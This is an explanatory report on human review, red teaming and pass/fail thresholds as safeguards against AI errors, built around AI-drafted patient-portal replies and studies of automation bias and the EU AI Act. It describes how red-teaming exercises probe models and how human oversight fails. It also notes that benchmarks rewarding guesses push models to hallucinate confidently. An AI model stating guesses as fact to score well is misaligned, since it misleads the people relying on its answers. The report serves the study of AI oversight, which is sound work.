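# Human Review, Adversarial Testing and Pass/Fail Thresholds as Safeguards Against AI Errors: The Evidence on How Well They Work

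## What the three safeguards are and which risks they address

A language model is an AI system that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. These systems make mistakes, and an organisation that uses one usually promises three safeguards: the system must reach a set score before release, testers try to make it fail, and a person checks its output before anyone acts on it.

### One reply to one patient

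Hospitals that use AI to draft replies to patients illustrate all three safeguards. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly 90% of American health systems have a patient portal, where patients can securely message their care team between visits. Message volume rose by 157% during the COVID-19 pandemic and stayed high. Clinicians at BJC HealthCare and the WashU School of Medicine receive more than 5 million messages a year, and they now have a drafting tool from Epic, which supplies their electronic medical record. The tool reads the patient's message, looks up relevant parts of the record and drafts a reply. WashU IT says that a member of the care team reviews, edits or discards every draft, and that the AI never writes to a patient directly.

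*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* includes a real draft from a Dutch-speaking setting, written for a patient who had caught norovirus and was going to send in a stool sample. The draft confirmed that the virus can stay in the stool for up to three weeks after the symptoms and advised sending the sample after that. The clinician agreed about the three weeks but told the patient to wait four, because the sample was for a calprotectin test, which looks for inflammation in the gut. The clinician also explained what would follow if the result was high and added some sympathy.

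Suppose the hospital had used all three safeguards. Months earlier, its staff would have run the tool on a few hundred old messages and switched it on only if, say, 95% of the drafts were acceptable. Testers would have tried to make it fail with a message based on a false premise, or with an urgent symptom mentioned in the middle of small talk. Both checks happen before release and don't involve this patient. The clinician's approval applies to each use, so it is the only safeguard in which anyone looks at the norovirus draft.

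### Hallucination, bias and robustness

A hallucination is an AI output that states something false or unsupported as if it were fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for and got three different, confident, wrong answers, including the name of an investment fund. Medical researchers often use a narrower definition. The study protocol *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)* defines a hallucination as any content that the source documents do not support, such as a therapy nobody discussed with the patient, and classifies omissions separately. Under that definition, leaving out a vital warning is not a hallucination, though it may do just as much harm.

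Kalai and colleagues trace the problem first to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next word from a huge body of text. Spelling follows patterns and the names of capital cities recur, so a model learns them well. An obscure person's birthday may appear once or never, and no pattern reveals it. But the model has learned what a birthday looks like, so it supplies a plausible date.

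The proof relates writing to a simpler task, sorting valid statements from invalid ones. Anyone can turn a language model into a sorter by checking whether it gives a statement a probability above a certain level. The sorter must err often on arbitrary facts, and the model's error rate when it writes is at least roughly twice the sorter's. As a rule of thumb in a simplified setting, if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The result holds even when the training text contains no falsehoods.

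Later training reduces these errors, but the usual tests encourage them by rewarding guesses. Most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a one-in-ten chance of being right scores a tenth of a point on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining.

Other explanations for hallucination differ on how far it can be fixed. Besides the statistical account, *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input. It also points to training on human ratings, since raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Xu's proof is the most pessimistic of these explanations, but it does not show how often errors occur in ordinary patient messages.

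Bias is a systematic difference, not justified by the task, in how an AI system treats groups of people. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, tested for it by removing medical cases in which sex matters to the medicine, such as pregnancy or prostate cancer, and then changing only "66-year-old male" to "66-year-old female" in the rest. Five models from 2024 and 2025 judged whether each patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral. For one of them, DeepSeek-R1-32B, the swap reduced agreement with the physicians' majority answer by more than 12 percentage points. This shows that a gender word changed the advice, but a further comparison is needed to show which gender is treated worse, and the result is bias in the strict sense only if the difference consistently goes in one direction.

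*A practical risk framework for large language model use* notes that models absorb the errors, biases and outdated information in their training text. If past clinicians took one group's pain less seriously, a model trained on their writing absorbs that bias.

Robustness is the ability of a system to keep working properly when inputs are unusual, reworded or deliberately hostile. Gourabathina and colleagues also rewrote patients' messages in a more emotional or colloquial tone. GPT-4o had matched the physicians' majority on 91.7% of the original decisions, slightly better than individual physicians at 90.5%, but its agreement fell by about 10 points on these versions. In case the rewriting had changed the medical content, the researchers repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority answer did not change. Across the gender and tone rewrites combined, GPT-4o still lost 3.6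 points and Qwen2.5-32B lost 13. An AI wrote the new versions, so messages from real anxious patients may affect a model differently. The fragility is not very surprising, because a system that predicts text from text uses every word of the message, including those that convey tone, and nothing guarantees that the symptoms alone will decide the answer.

Clinicians can detect some of the three risks more easily than others. A clinician with the record open can spot an invented test result. Bias is harder to detect because a clinician who reads one reply to one woman does not know what reply a man with the same complaint would have received. Somebody has to run matched cases before release or compare many replies afterwards. Weak robustness likewise shows up only when somebody varies the input, as adversarial testers do.

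### Forms of human review

The portal has a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve, edit or reject the AI output before it takes effect. Human oversight is a broader term. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions, defines it in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) as having at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. Some laws now require this kind of oversight, and organisations arrange it in several ways.

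The strictest form of human review is approval of every output. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, a review of medical uses, recommends it for drafted messages, along with a clear route for escalating urgent ones. Reviewing a sample takes less work, since someone reads perhaps one reply in fifty after they are sent. This can reveal a pattern of errors, but patients may have already read the incorrect replies.

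In flagged-case review, people see only the outputs that a rule or program marks as doubtful. The EDPS gives the example of a welfare system that refers a case to an official when income records conflict with the applicant's declaration. It also warns that a system may not refer a case, even when its uncertainty is high, unless its designers built in a way to do so. Finally, a supervisor may watch a running system and be able to stop it, like the driver of a partly self-driving car.

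The reviewer's job needs time, evidence, skill and authority, though in different measure for each arrangement.

| Form of review | Time | Evidence | Skill | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every output | Minutes for each item, at the pace items arrive | Message, record and draft side by side | Enough to have written the reply unaided | To edit or discard any draft |
| Review of a sample | Protected hours, with no queue waiting | A random draw of drafts and sent replies | An eye for patterns across cases | To get the tool changed or withdrawn |
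| Review of flagged cases | Longer per case, since the hard ones arrive | The reason for the flag, and some unflagged cases for comparison | Specialist judgement | To decide the case afresh |
| Supervision with power to stop | Constant attention, and enough warning to react | A live view of the system and its known limits | Knowledge of what normal operation looks like | To halt the system without asking first |

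Of these, authority is the easiest to grant on paper only. When Ofqual, the English exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020, it set up an external advisory group, but the EDPS points out that the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. Even reviewers with full formal powers may hold back because they fear the machine will turn out to be right, or because they feel unqualified to object when the material is highly specialised. The EDPS therefore wants systems to show a confidence score and a rationale with each output. Reviewers may also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion, such as a finished draft, with less checking than it needs.

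### Adversarial testing and adversarial review

In adversarial testing, or red teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail so that its weaknesses can be found and fixed. CSET (2025), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, traces the name to American war games, in which "blue teams" fought an enemy "red team". Computer security borrowed it for hired attackers who try to break into a network. AI testers typically receive a list of things the model must not do, then prompt it repeatedly, changing tactics as they go. The usual summary figure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that a grader judges to have produced the unwanted behaviour.

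A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed attack proves very little, so CSET treats red-team results as a snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions. Testers who probe only the language model will also miss faults in how the portal tool fetches a patient's record.

The term "red teaming" is used loosely, and CSET notes that some practitioners apply it to tests with no adversary. NAAIMES (2026), in a best-practice document for evaluators, reserves it for adversarial probing for vulnerabilities and leaves it out of its guidance on other evaluations. The narrower sense is more useful because it distinguishes searching for unusual inputs, as an attacker would, from ordinary testing, which samples what users normally send.

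Adversarial review differs from adversarial testing, despite the similar name. In adversarial review, a person or another AI looks for reasons to reject one particular output. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes a reviewer built at Stanford. A second model receives the patient's message, the draft and details from the record, and first checks whether the draft contains any error. If it finds one, it picks from a list of 59 error codes, which range from clinical reasoning to privacy. An enhanced version also receives up to five similar past messages with the clinicians' replies. Given the norovirus draft, such a reviewer might find earlier advice about calprotectin samples and flag the three weeks.

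Red-teamers can finish their testing before any patient sends a message, while an adversarial reviewer of the kind Chen and colleagues propose checks every draft before it reaches the clinician.

### Evaluation thresholds

An evaluation threshold is a score, fixed in advance, that a system must reach before anyone may release or use it. It needs a test set, a grader, a metric, a cut-off and an action that follows a failure. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) built the first three for this task in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*

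One test set pairs 300 real patient messages with replies that clinicians were paid to write without the usual time pressure. Another pairs 300 real messages with the replies that busy clinicians actually sent. The choice between them matters because a tool could do well against the second set of replies and badly against the first.

The grader is the person, rule or AI model that decides whether an output counts as a failure. Seegmiller and colleagues trained a language model to search the draft for content matching each sentence of the clinician's reply, and they checked its decisions against those of expert annotators. By contrast, among the 23 studies that Hu and colleagues reviewed, one relied on two specialists and another on 1,455 respondents from a patient advisory committee.

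The metric turns the grader's decisions into a number, which here estimates how much editing a draft would save. Recall (R) is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contains, and precision (P) is the share of the draft that the clinician could keep. The score combines them as 2PR/(P + R), so a draft with a recall of 0.8 and a precision of 0.5 scores about 0.62. Wordy drafts score lower, which is fair because they need cutting. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* records a 103-word draft that a physician replaced with 59 words. The score is a reasonable measure of workload but a poor measure of danger, because a missing pleasantry lowers it as much as a missing warning.

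A metric can also change what developers build. Kalai and colleagues suggest giving the model the test's scoring rules and awarding partial credit for abstaining. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 of a point, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right.

Seegmiller and colleagues set no cut-off because they were comparing models, not deciding whether to release one. A hospital that wants a threshold has to pick the number itself, preferably before it sees the results. It also has to state what it will do if the tool scores below that number, because a low score doesn't stop a launch by itself. The hospital might delay the launch, restrict the tool to questions about appointments, or drop it.

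*A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* (Gleason, Kidu and colleagues, 2026) describes a sandbox at Johns Hopkins, separate from the live medical record, where staff can test AI on 6,941 real messages from 497 patients. The sandbox cannot yet import demographic data, so staff cannot use it to check for bias across patient groups. Fixed pass/fail thresholds are harder to find than test facilities. In Becker's Hospital Review's *How do hospitals define 'safe to deploy' for AI?*, the chief medical information officer of UC Irvine Health lists clinical validation, bias mitigation and "real-world performance", but gives no number for any of them.

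There is also no settled standard to copy. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". A later NIST draft, which ANSI (2026) summarises, offers organisations a method for building their own assessments.

### Residual risk and how to count it

Residual risk is the risk that remains after a safeguard is applied. For the portal, it depends on how often drafts contain errors, how many of those errors still reach patients, and how much harm they cause.

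Two rates affect whether a reviewer improves the final result. The catch rate is the share of AI errors that the reviewer detects and corrects. The wrongful override rate is the share of correct AI outputs that the reviewer changes to something wrong. For example, a reviewer who rewrote every draft from scratch might catch every error but add many new ones.

Calculating either rate requires knowing which drafts were wrong, and reviewers' changes don't always settle that. The clinician accepted the draft's claim about the virus but still preferred four weeks to the draft's three. One researcher would record this as a caught error and another as a difference of opinion. Some researchers avoid this problem by running a planted-error study, in which they insert known mistakes into the material and count how many the reviewer finds.

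A threshold can fail by giving a false pass, in which a system scores above the threshold although its true performance is below it. The test messages may have been too few or too easy, or the grader too lenient. Once the tool is in use, the clinicians who approve its drafts face more errors than anyone planned for, and the good test score may falsely reassure them.

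## Three views of how far these safeguards can be trusted

All sides agree that the three safeguards are imperfect, but they disagree about what an organisation may conclude from having them. The European Union's lawmakers and at least some leading AI developers hold that several imperfect safeguards together can reduce risk to an acceptable level. Critics answer that the safeguards often reassure people without protecting them. Others would credit a safeguard only with its measured effects. Few writers hold just one of these views, and some of the sharpest critics have also proposed ways to measure those effects.

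### Imperfect safeguards, used together, make risk acceptable

Suppose one in twenty drafts from a patient-portal tool contains an error, so that 10,000 messages produce 500 wrong drafts. If testing and repairs before release halve that number, 250 remain, and if clinicians then catch two thirds of those, about 83 reach patients. Together the two safeguards remove five errors in six, although neither is impressive alone. The hospital can then ask whether faster replies justify 83 mistakes, many of them small. Tired clinicians who write every reply themselves also make mistakes, so the sensible comparison is with their error rate rather than with zero errors.

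The EU turned this kind of reasoning into legal duties in the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence. The duties fall mainly on providers, the companies that develop "high-risk" systems such as software that ranks job applicants. *Article 9*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires a provider to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider must estimate these risks for both intended use and foreseeable misuse, add what it learns after release, and act on the results. It should design out risks where technically feasible, control the others, and give the organisations that use the system information and, where appropriate, training. The risk that remains must be acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole.

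Providers must also test the system before release, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. Fixing the threshold first stops a company from lowering the pass mark after a disappointing result. A probabilistic threshold allows for some failures. A provider might, for example, aim to show that its product misses an urgent symptom in at most one message in 1,000. The Act contains no such figure, and Article 9 leaves open who decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A defender of the Act would reply that no single figure could suit both a program that ranks CVs and one that monitors a heart.

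The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness. The provider must declare the accuracy levels, and the metrics behind them, in the instructions for use. The system should also tolerate faults, through backups if necessary, and withstand outsiders who tamper with its training data or craft inputs to cause a mistake. The declaration may be the most useful of these duties for a buyer, because a hospital that knows how often a tool errs, and on what sort of message, can decide how much checking to pay for.

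The European Commission's *Article 14* aims human oversight particularly at risks that persist despite the law's other requirements, so reviewers are supposed to back up a sound system rather than make up for a bad one. They must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the best-known weakness of human oversight, which the article mentions by name.

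For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a list of suspects, the Act also requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. But EU or national law can waive the second check in policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. The check may matter most in these settings, because a false match can lead to someone losing their liberty.

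None of these three articles is binding yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules, which had a general start date of 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Lawmakers said they delayed the rules because the technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. Words such as "appropriate" and "acceptable" therefore still have little agreed meaning, and there is no record of how the whole scheme works in practice, although the delay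 is not evidence against the Act's logic.

Developers reason in a similar way. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI spent more than six months on adversarial testing of GPT-4 before release and used the results of early rounds to choose which risks to examine next. When NIST asked for public comments on such testing, OpenAI was among those recommending that evaluators examine both the model and the complete system around it. NIST's draft guidance also leaves organisations to build their own assessments. The common idea is that people close to a particular use should choose the checks and decide how much risk to accept.

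### The safeguards often give false assurance

The oldest form of the opposing argument comes from industrial plants. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating a process to eliminate problems with its human operator can enlarge those problems. Designers who distrust operators automate whatever they can and leave the operators with what Bainbridge called "an arbitrary collection of tasks", often with little thought given to supporting those tasks. The operator typically has to check that the system is working and, if it isn't, call someone more experienced or take over. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a later work in the same tradition, uses "irony" in Bainbridge's sense, defining it as a solution that makes the original problem bigger.

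The irony about monitoring matters most for AI. A company installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. The operator cannot follow the computer's rules in real time, and so can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge called this an impossible task, in a passage that the EDPS quotes.

The argument only partly applies to a clinician reviewing a draft reply. The draft stays on the screen next to the record that might contradict it, whereas a chemical process keeps moving while the operator thinks. Checking a date against a record is also easier than composing a letter. But the argument gets stronger as the AI improves. Once the tool's advice on calprotectin reflects more knowledge than the person approving it has, that person may be able to judge little more than whether the reply reads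 well and fits the record.

Madeleine Elish, who studies how people and machines share responsibility, uses the term "moral crumple zone" to describe what happens after an automated system fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, as the EDPS relays the idea, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice on the speed sensors interrupted the airspeed data, the autopilot disengaged, and pilots without adequate training for flying manually in that situation failed to recover from a stall. All 228 people on board died. Attributing such an accident to "pilot error" explains only its last few minutes and leaves out the earlier training, cockpit design and procedures.

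A clinician who approves a harmful draft is in a similar position. The vendor built the tool and managers set how many messages each person must clear in an hour, but the reply goes out under the clinician's name. If Elish is right, an organisation has a reason to keep a human reviewer even if that person catches no errors, because the reviewer can be held responsible. The fact that an organisation keeps a reviewer would then not be evidence that the review works.

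Requiring human oversight can make matters worse. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and found that they are based on the assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Green argues that where people cannot, requiring human review makes a faulty or controversial algorithm look legitimate, gives the public a false sense of security, and lets vendors and agencies escape accountability. Without a reviewer to point to, an agency might have had to fix the algorithm or drop it.

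Australia's Robodebt scheme, one of the cases in the EDPS report, fits this description closely. From 2016 to 2019 it compared tax records with the income welfare recipients had reported, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but many processed them without doing so properly, under targets that rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy. The EDPS also warns that organisations may test a system less thoroughly when they expect people to catch its defects. If that happens, the calculation that reduced 500 errors to 83 is wrong from the start, because testing catches fewer errors once a reviewer is added.

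The AI Act's drafters foresaw part of this problem. Article 9 requires providers to consider how the various requirements may interact, and Article 14 covers automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* examines Article 14 and finds that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a vendor can warn a clinician about over-reliance but can't change the context by giving them three more minutes for each message.

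Critics make a similar case against adversarial testing. Feffer and colleagues used public reports to study six red-teaming exercises: one each on Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4 and DeepMind's Gopher, two on Anthropic's Claude models, and a public event at the DEF CON hacker convention. Every exercise exposed problematic behaviour, and none led to a decision to withhold the model. The companies proposed or made fixes but often gave no details, and there was no standard for reporting whether a fix had worked. Only half of the exercises led to published examples of the harmful outputs.

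The choice of testers also affected the findings. Testers recruited from the general public had around 30 to 50 minutes for a task, and some kept returning to the failures that were easiest to produce, so harder ones may have gone untested. Experts had more time and explored risks in more depth. Feffer and colleagues also point out that a company's own testers may never recommend blocking a release because they have a conflict of interest, while outside testers who would recommend it usually can't enforce it.

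Feffer and colleagues conclude that red-teaming can turn into "approval-stamping", in which a company announces that it did the testing but leaves out what it found or fixed. They write that presenting such testing as an answer to every risk verges on "security theater", meaning measures that make people feel safer without making them safer. Their claim is narrower than that phrase suggests when quoted alone. In all six cases they examined, the testers found harms that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, and they allow that companies may do better work in private.

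Their most striking finding, that no exercise stopped a release, is also weaker than it looks, because they found their cases by searching for reports and news stories, and a company that shelves a model after bad results has little reason to publish a report about it. Their evidence on follow-up is stronger. When outside researchers told developers about weaknesses, the weaknesses mostly persisted. In a rare exception, OpenAI changed ChatGPT to reduce the chance that one attack would expose training data, but only after the researchers published their findings, 90 days after first telling the company.

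Feffer and colleagues also argue, less convincingly, that researchers focus too much on disputed risks. Of the 104 research papers they classified, 69 dealt only with risks people disagree about, such as hate speech, and 19 only with risks everyone accepts as harmful, such as leaks of private data. But people also disagree about what counts as unfair treatment, and a hospital would still need to test for bias. More usefully, they suggest that testers define the harm, and defend their definition, before they start.

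### A safeguard counts only as far as someone has measured its effect

A hospital could settle much of this argument, at least for its own tool, by measuring whether human oversight improves outcomes. While the AI Act was still a draft, *Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023), a brief from the German economic research institute ZEW, proposed making such measurement compulsory. Overseers can overrule correct advice as well as miss wrong advice, so Walter's basic test compares outcomes under human oversight with those that would have followed had nobody intervened.

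If 100 of 1,000 drafts are wrong, and clinicians correct 60 of them but spoil 20 good ones, 60 wrong replies go out instead of the 100 that would have gone out without review. Suppose the vendor then improves the tool so that only 30 drafts are wrong. If the same clinicians correct 18 of these and again spoil 20 good ones, 32 wrong replies go out, two more than with no review. The clinicians have not changed, and the hospital would not notice that their review now adds errors unless it counted both the wrong drafts they missed and the good ones they spoiled.

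Walter wanted such a test for every high-risk use, with feedback to reviewers on their past decisions where feasible. If human oversight failed to prevent harm, or added to it, Walter thought the law should limit or prohibit oversight in that use. The law would then sometimes forbid what Article 14 requires. Walter also complained that the draft Act ignored human error in supervision. That criticism is too strong for the Act now in force, which names automation bias. But the articles on risk management and oversight contain no explicit duty to compare results with and without the reviewer, so Walter's main proposal has not been adopted.

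Green would replace human oversight with institutional oversight as the central way of regulating government algorithms. Walter presents Green as wanting to abandon human oversight altogether, but this proposal is milder. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval. This moves the burden of proof from the official who reviews cases to the agency. The public could reject even an accurate algorithm if people objected to its purpose.

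The EDPS agrees that evidence is needed and calls for standard metrics of how well overseers perform. It gives the example of an outside audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases. That figure alone doesn't show how well the officers performed, because they might have overruled the system only when it was wrong, or they might have approved nearly everything without reading it. Telling these possibilities apart requires cases where the right answer is known.

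Software already inserts fictional threats at unpredictable moments into the X-ray images that security screeners examine, and tells the screeners at once whether they spotted each one. The EDPS recommends this mainly because it keeps people alert, but it also continuously measures the share of planted threats they catch under working conditions. A hospital could do much the same by occasionally adding a draft with a deliberate error to the review queue, provided that the software intercepts the draft before it reaches a patient.

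Results like these could guide the division of work between people and AI. The EDPS says it is misleading to assume that the two will make up for each other's weaknesses under the usual plan, which gives routine tasks to the machine and leaves nuance to people. People may over-trust an opaque system or hesitate to overrule it, and the system lacks the context to adapt to them. A hospital might instead divide the work according to its own measurements. It could let the tool answer questions about appointments without review if reviewers add nothing there, and have clinicians approve every draft about medication if they catch many errors. For chest pain, it might switch the tool off. Some systems should be rejected before the division of work is even considered, and the EDPS would reject emotion recognition in recruitment whatever oversight accompanied it.

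It is also hard to measure how well these safeguards work. For many decisions nobody ever learns the right answer: an employer who rejects an applicant does not find out how that person would have done the job. Results also go out of date. Walter expects feedback to help most where the algorithm, the task and the decision-makers stay the same, which is difficult to achieve when vendors keep replacing their models. Very rare disasters may not appear in any affordable test. People also want human review for reasons other than accuracy, such as having someone who can listen to an objection and change the decision. Review could still be valuable for those reasons if it caught few errors, but the organisation should then stop describing it as a way of catching them.

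### Where the views part

The three views differ mostly on matters of fact, nearly all of which appear in the calculation at the start of this section. That calculation rests on the assumption that clinicians catch two thirds of the wrong drafts they see. If Bainbridge is right, the figure is probably lower, particularly where the tool has more information than the reviewer. We therefore need evidence on whether reviewers catch errors at all, and on whether they also correct biased advice, which the European Commission has tested with professionals in hiring and lending. The calculation also leaves out any good drafts that clinicians made worse, so even a respectable catch rate would not show that reviewers help on balance.

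The other safeguards need the same scrutiny. In the example, testing and repairs halved the errors, but that was an assumption. Real testers may find the failures that matter to patients, or only those they can produce in half an hour, and the repairs may not last. A system may also pass when it should have failed, so it matters how much a pass can prove.

The most important assumption, and the easiest to overlook, is that errors the testers miss are no harder than others for clinicians to catch. Multiplying the safeguards' failure rates together depends on it. But the 250 drafts that got past the testers may have done so because their mistakes are hard to see, such as a plausible waiting time for a stool sample, in which case clinicians will tend to miss them too. If clinicians catch only one in five of those drafts, 200 wrong replies reach patients instead of 83.

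## Do human reviewers catch AI's mistakes?

In the experiment closest to the patient-portal example, physicians missed about two thirds of the wrong drafts, twice the one-third share used in that example's calculation. Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, gave 20 practising primary care physicians a simulated inbox with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained planted errors. The physicians sent between 35% and 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited. If clinicians in the portal example missed two thirds of the 250 wrong drafts that survived testing, about 167 would reach patients, instead of 83.

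The experiment was small, with twenty physicians and four errors, and nobody's health depended on the simulated inbox, so the figure for working clinicians could be much higher or lower. The type of error seems to have mattered little. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that the reviewing physicians in Biro's planted-error study caught omissions about as often as objective errors. This is a little surprising, because a missing warning leaves nothing on the screen that looks wrong.

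### How a wrong draft gets approved

To catch and correct an error, a reviewer usually has to suspect that the output might be wrong, look at the right part of it, understand what they find there, and make the effort to change it. Reviewers can fail at any of these steps.

Reviewers have little reason to suspect an error, because a language model writes false sentences as fluently as true ones. Fox and colleagues audited three commercial AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the medical note. Two of the three produced notes of telephone consultations that described a physical examination. Any clinician who stopped to think would realise that nobody can examine a patient's abdomen by telephone, but the passage reads like the examination paragraph in every other note, so nothing in it prompts the clinician to stop.

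Reviewers also become less suspicious when errors are rare. Suppose a perfect checker spends three minutes on each draft. If one draft in 20 is wrong, they find a mistake every hour on average. If the tool improves so that only one in 200 is wrong, they work ten hours per mistake. After so many good drafts, they come to see checking as a waste of time, and for any single draft they are nearly always right. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Others said they checked less when they were short of time or when the task seemed unimportant.

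Automation bias affects even reviewers who check the AI's answer. They start from that answer rather than from the case and look for a reason to reject it. A clinician who would have written "four weeks" unaided may accept the AI's "three weeks". Some reviewers defer because they think the AI is more likely to be right than they are, and some because they feel the decision is no longer really theirs.

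Finally, reviewers can approve a draft with one click, but to correct it they have to find the right answer and type it in while the next message waits.

### Deferring to the machine

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), radiologists often failed to correct wrong suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The study had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a scan looks. Each scan came with a suggested grade, which the researchers had chosen and sometimes made wrong on purpose. When the suggestion was right, readers at every level of experience gave the correct grade about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, very experienced readers were correct in about 45% of cases, moderately experienced readers in about 25% and inexperienced readers in about 20%.

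The researchers simulated the AI, so their experiment measures how radiologists respond to bad advice, not how often real software gives it. Real software may do more good than harm even if its users are prone to automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a large Swedish trial in which AI-supported reading raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women screened.

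The mammogram experiment also leaves open whether the radiologists would have followed a colleague's wrong suggestion as readily as an AI's. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this question with more than 1,300 teachers in Greece. The teachers all reviewed the same student work, with a score that the researchers had made too harsh or too lenient. The researchers told some teachers that a person had given the score and others that an AI had. The teachers then revised the score, and the researchers measured how far the revised score still was from an objective rating.

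When the score was too harsh, the gap that remained after the teachers' review was 22% larger under the AI label. For example, if teachers left a mark 10 points too low when they thought a person had set it, they would leave it 12.2 points too low when they thought an AI had. When the score was too lenient, the difference between the two labels was not statistically significant. A further analysis linked more than half of the effect for harsh scores to the teachers' belief that the algorithm was capable and responsible. This explanation is less certain than the main result because the researchers did not vary those beliefs directly.

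The title of Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* is too broad, since the teachers trusted the AI more only when it was too strict. The 22% compares two groups of reviewers who both corrected too little, and is not the share of errors that anyone missed. The experiment isolates the effect of the word "AI" better than any other study here, and it involved a large number of professionals doing a familiar task. Monash University adds that younger teachers, those with postgraduate qualifications and those confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade, so it might be a mistake for a school to choose its AI reviewers from its keenest users.

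Reviewers trained to evaluate AI output critically can still be misled by its errors. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI literacy, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. One group received sound advice throughout, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The first group scored 84.9% on average and the second 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, they lowered those scores by about 28 points on average.

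The trial shows that 20 hours of training left a lot of automation bias in place. Untrained physicians might have done even worse, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. Sánchez does not think the medical evidence as a whole establishes how large or lasting the harm from relying on AI is, because it comes from single studies or from designs with clear limits. That seems right about the size of the effect, but the direction is harder to doubt, given that radiologists, teachers and physicians all moved towards the wrong answer.

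### Making corrections costs effort

The largest of these experiments took place outside medicine. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck and colleagues (2026) asked 2,784 participants to check figures that an AI had extracted from tables in companies' greenhouse gas reports. Participants could accept each figure or flag it as wrong, and some also had to type the correct figure whenever they flagged one. Those participants made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures than the ones who only had to flag errors.

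If a correction as small as copying a number from a table puts people off, rewriting a paragraph of medical advice presumably puts them off more, although the researchers did not test this. The result also makes counts of reviewers' edits harder to interpret. When a hospital sees few edits to its drafts, the tool may be good, or the software may make editing a nuisance.

Beck and colleagues also offered a bonus payment for accuracy, but it made no meaningful difference. It also didn't matter whether the AI's first three suggestions were all right or all wrong. This is some evidence against the idea that early success makes reviewers too trusting, but three tables are a much shorter track record than months of good drafts.

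The strongest predictor of performance was participants' attitude to AI, which the researchers had surveyed in a subset a week earlier. Sceptics detected errors more reliably, and people who favoured automation accepted wrong suggestions more often. The sceptics were also more accurate overall, so they weren't just flagging everything. But the researchers did not assign these attitudes, and sceptical people may differ in other ways, such as how carefully they read. The finding about typing is firmer because the researchers controlled who had to type.

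### Confident reviewers of faulty code

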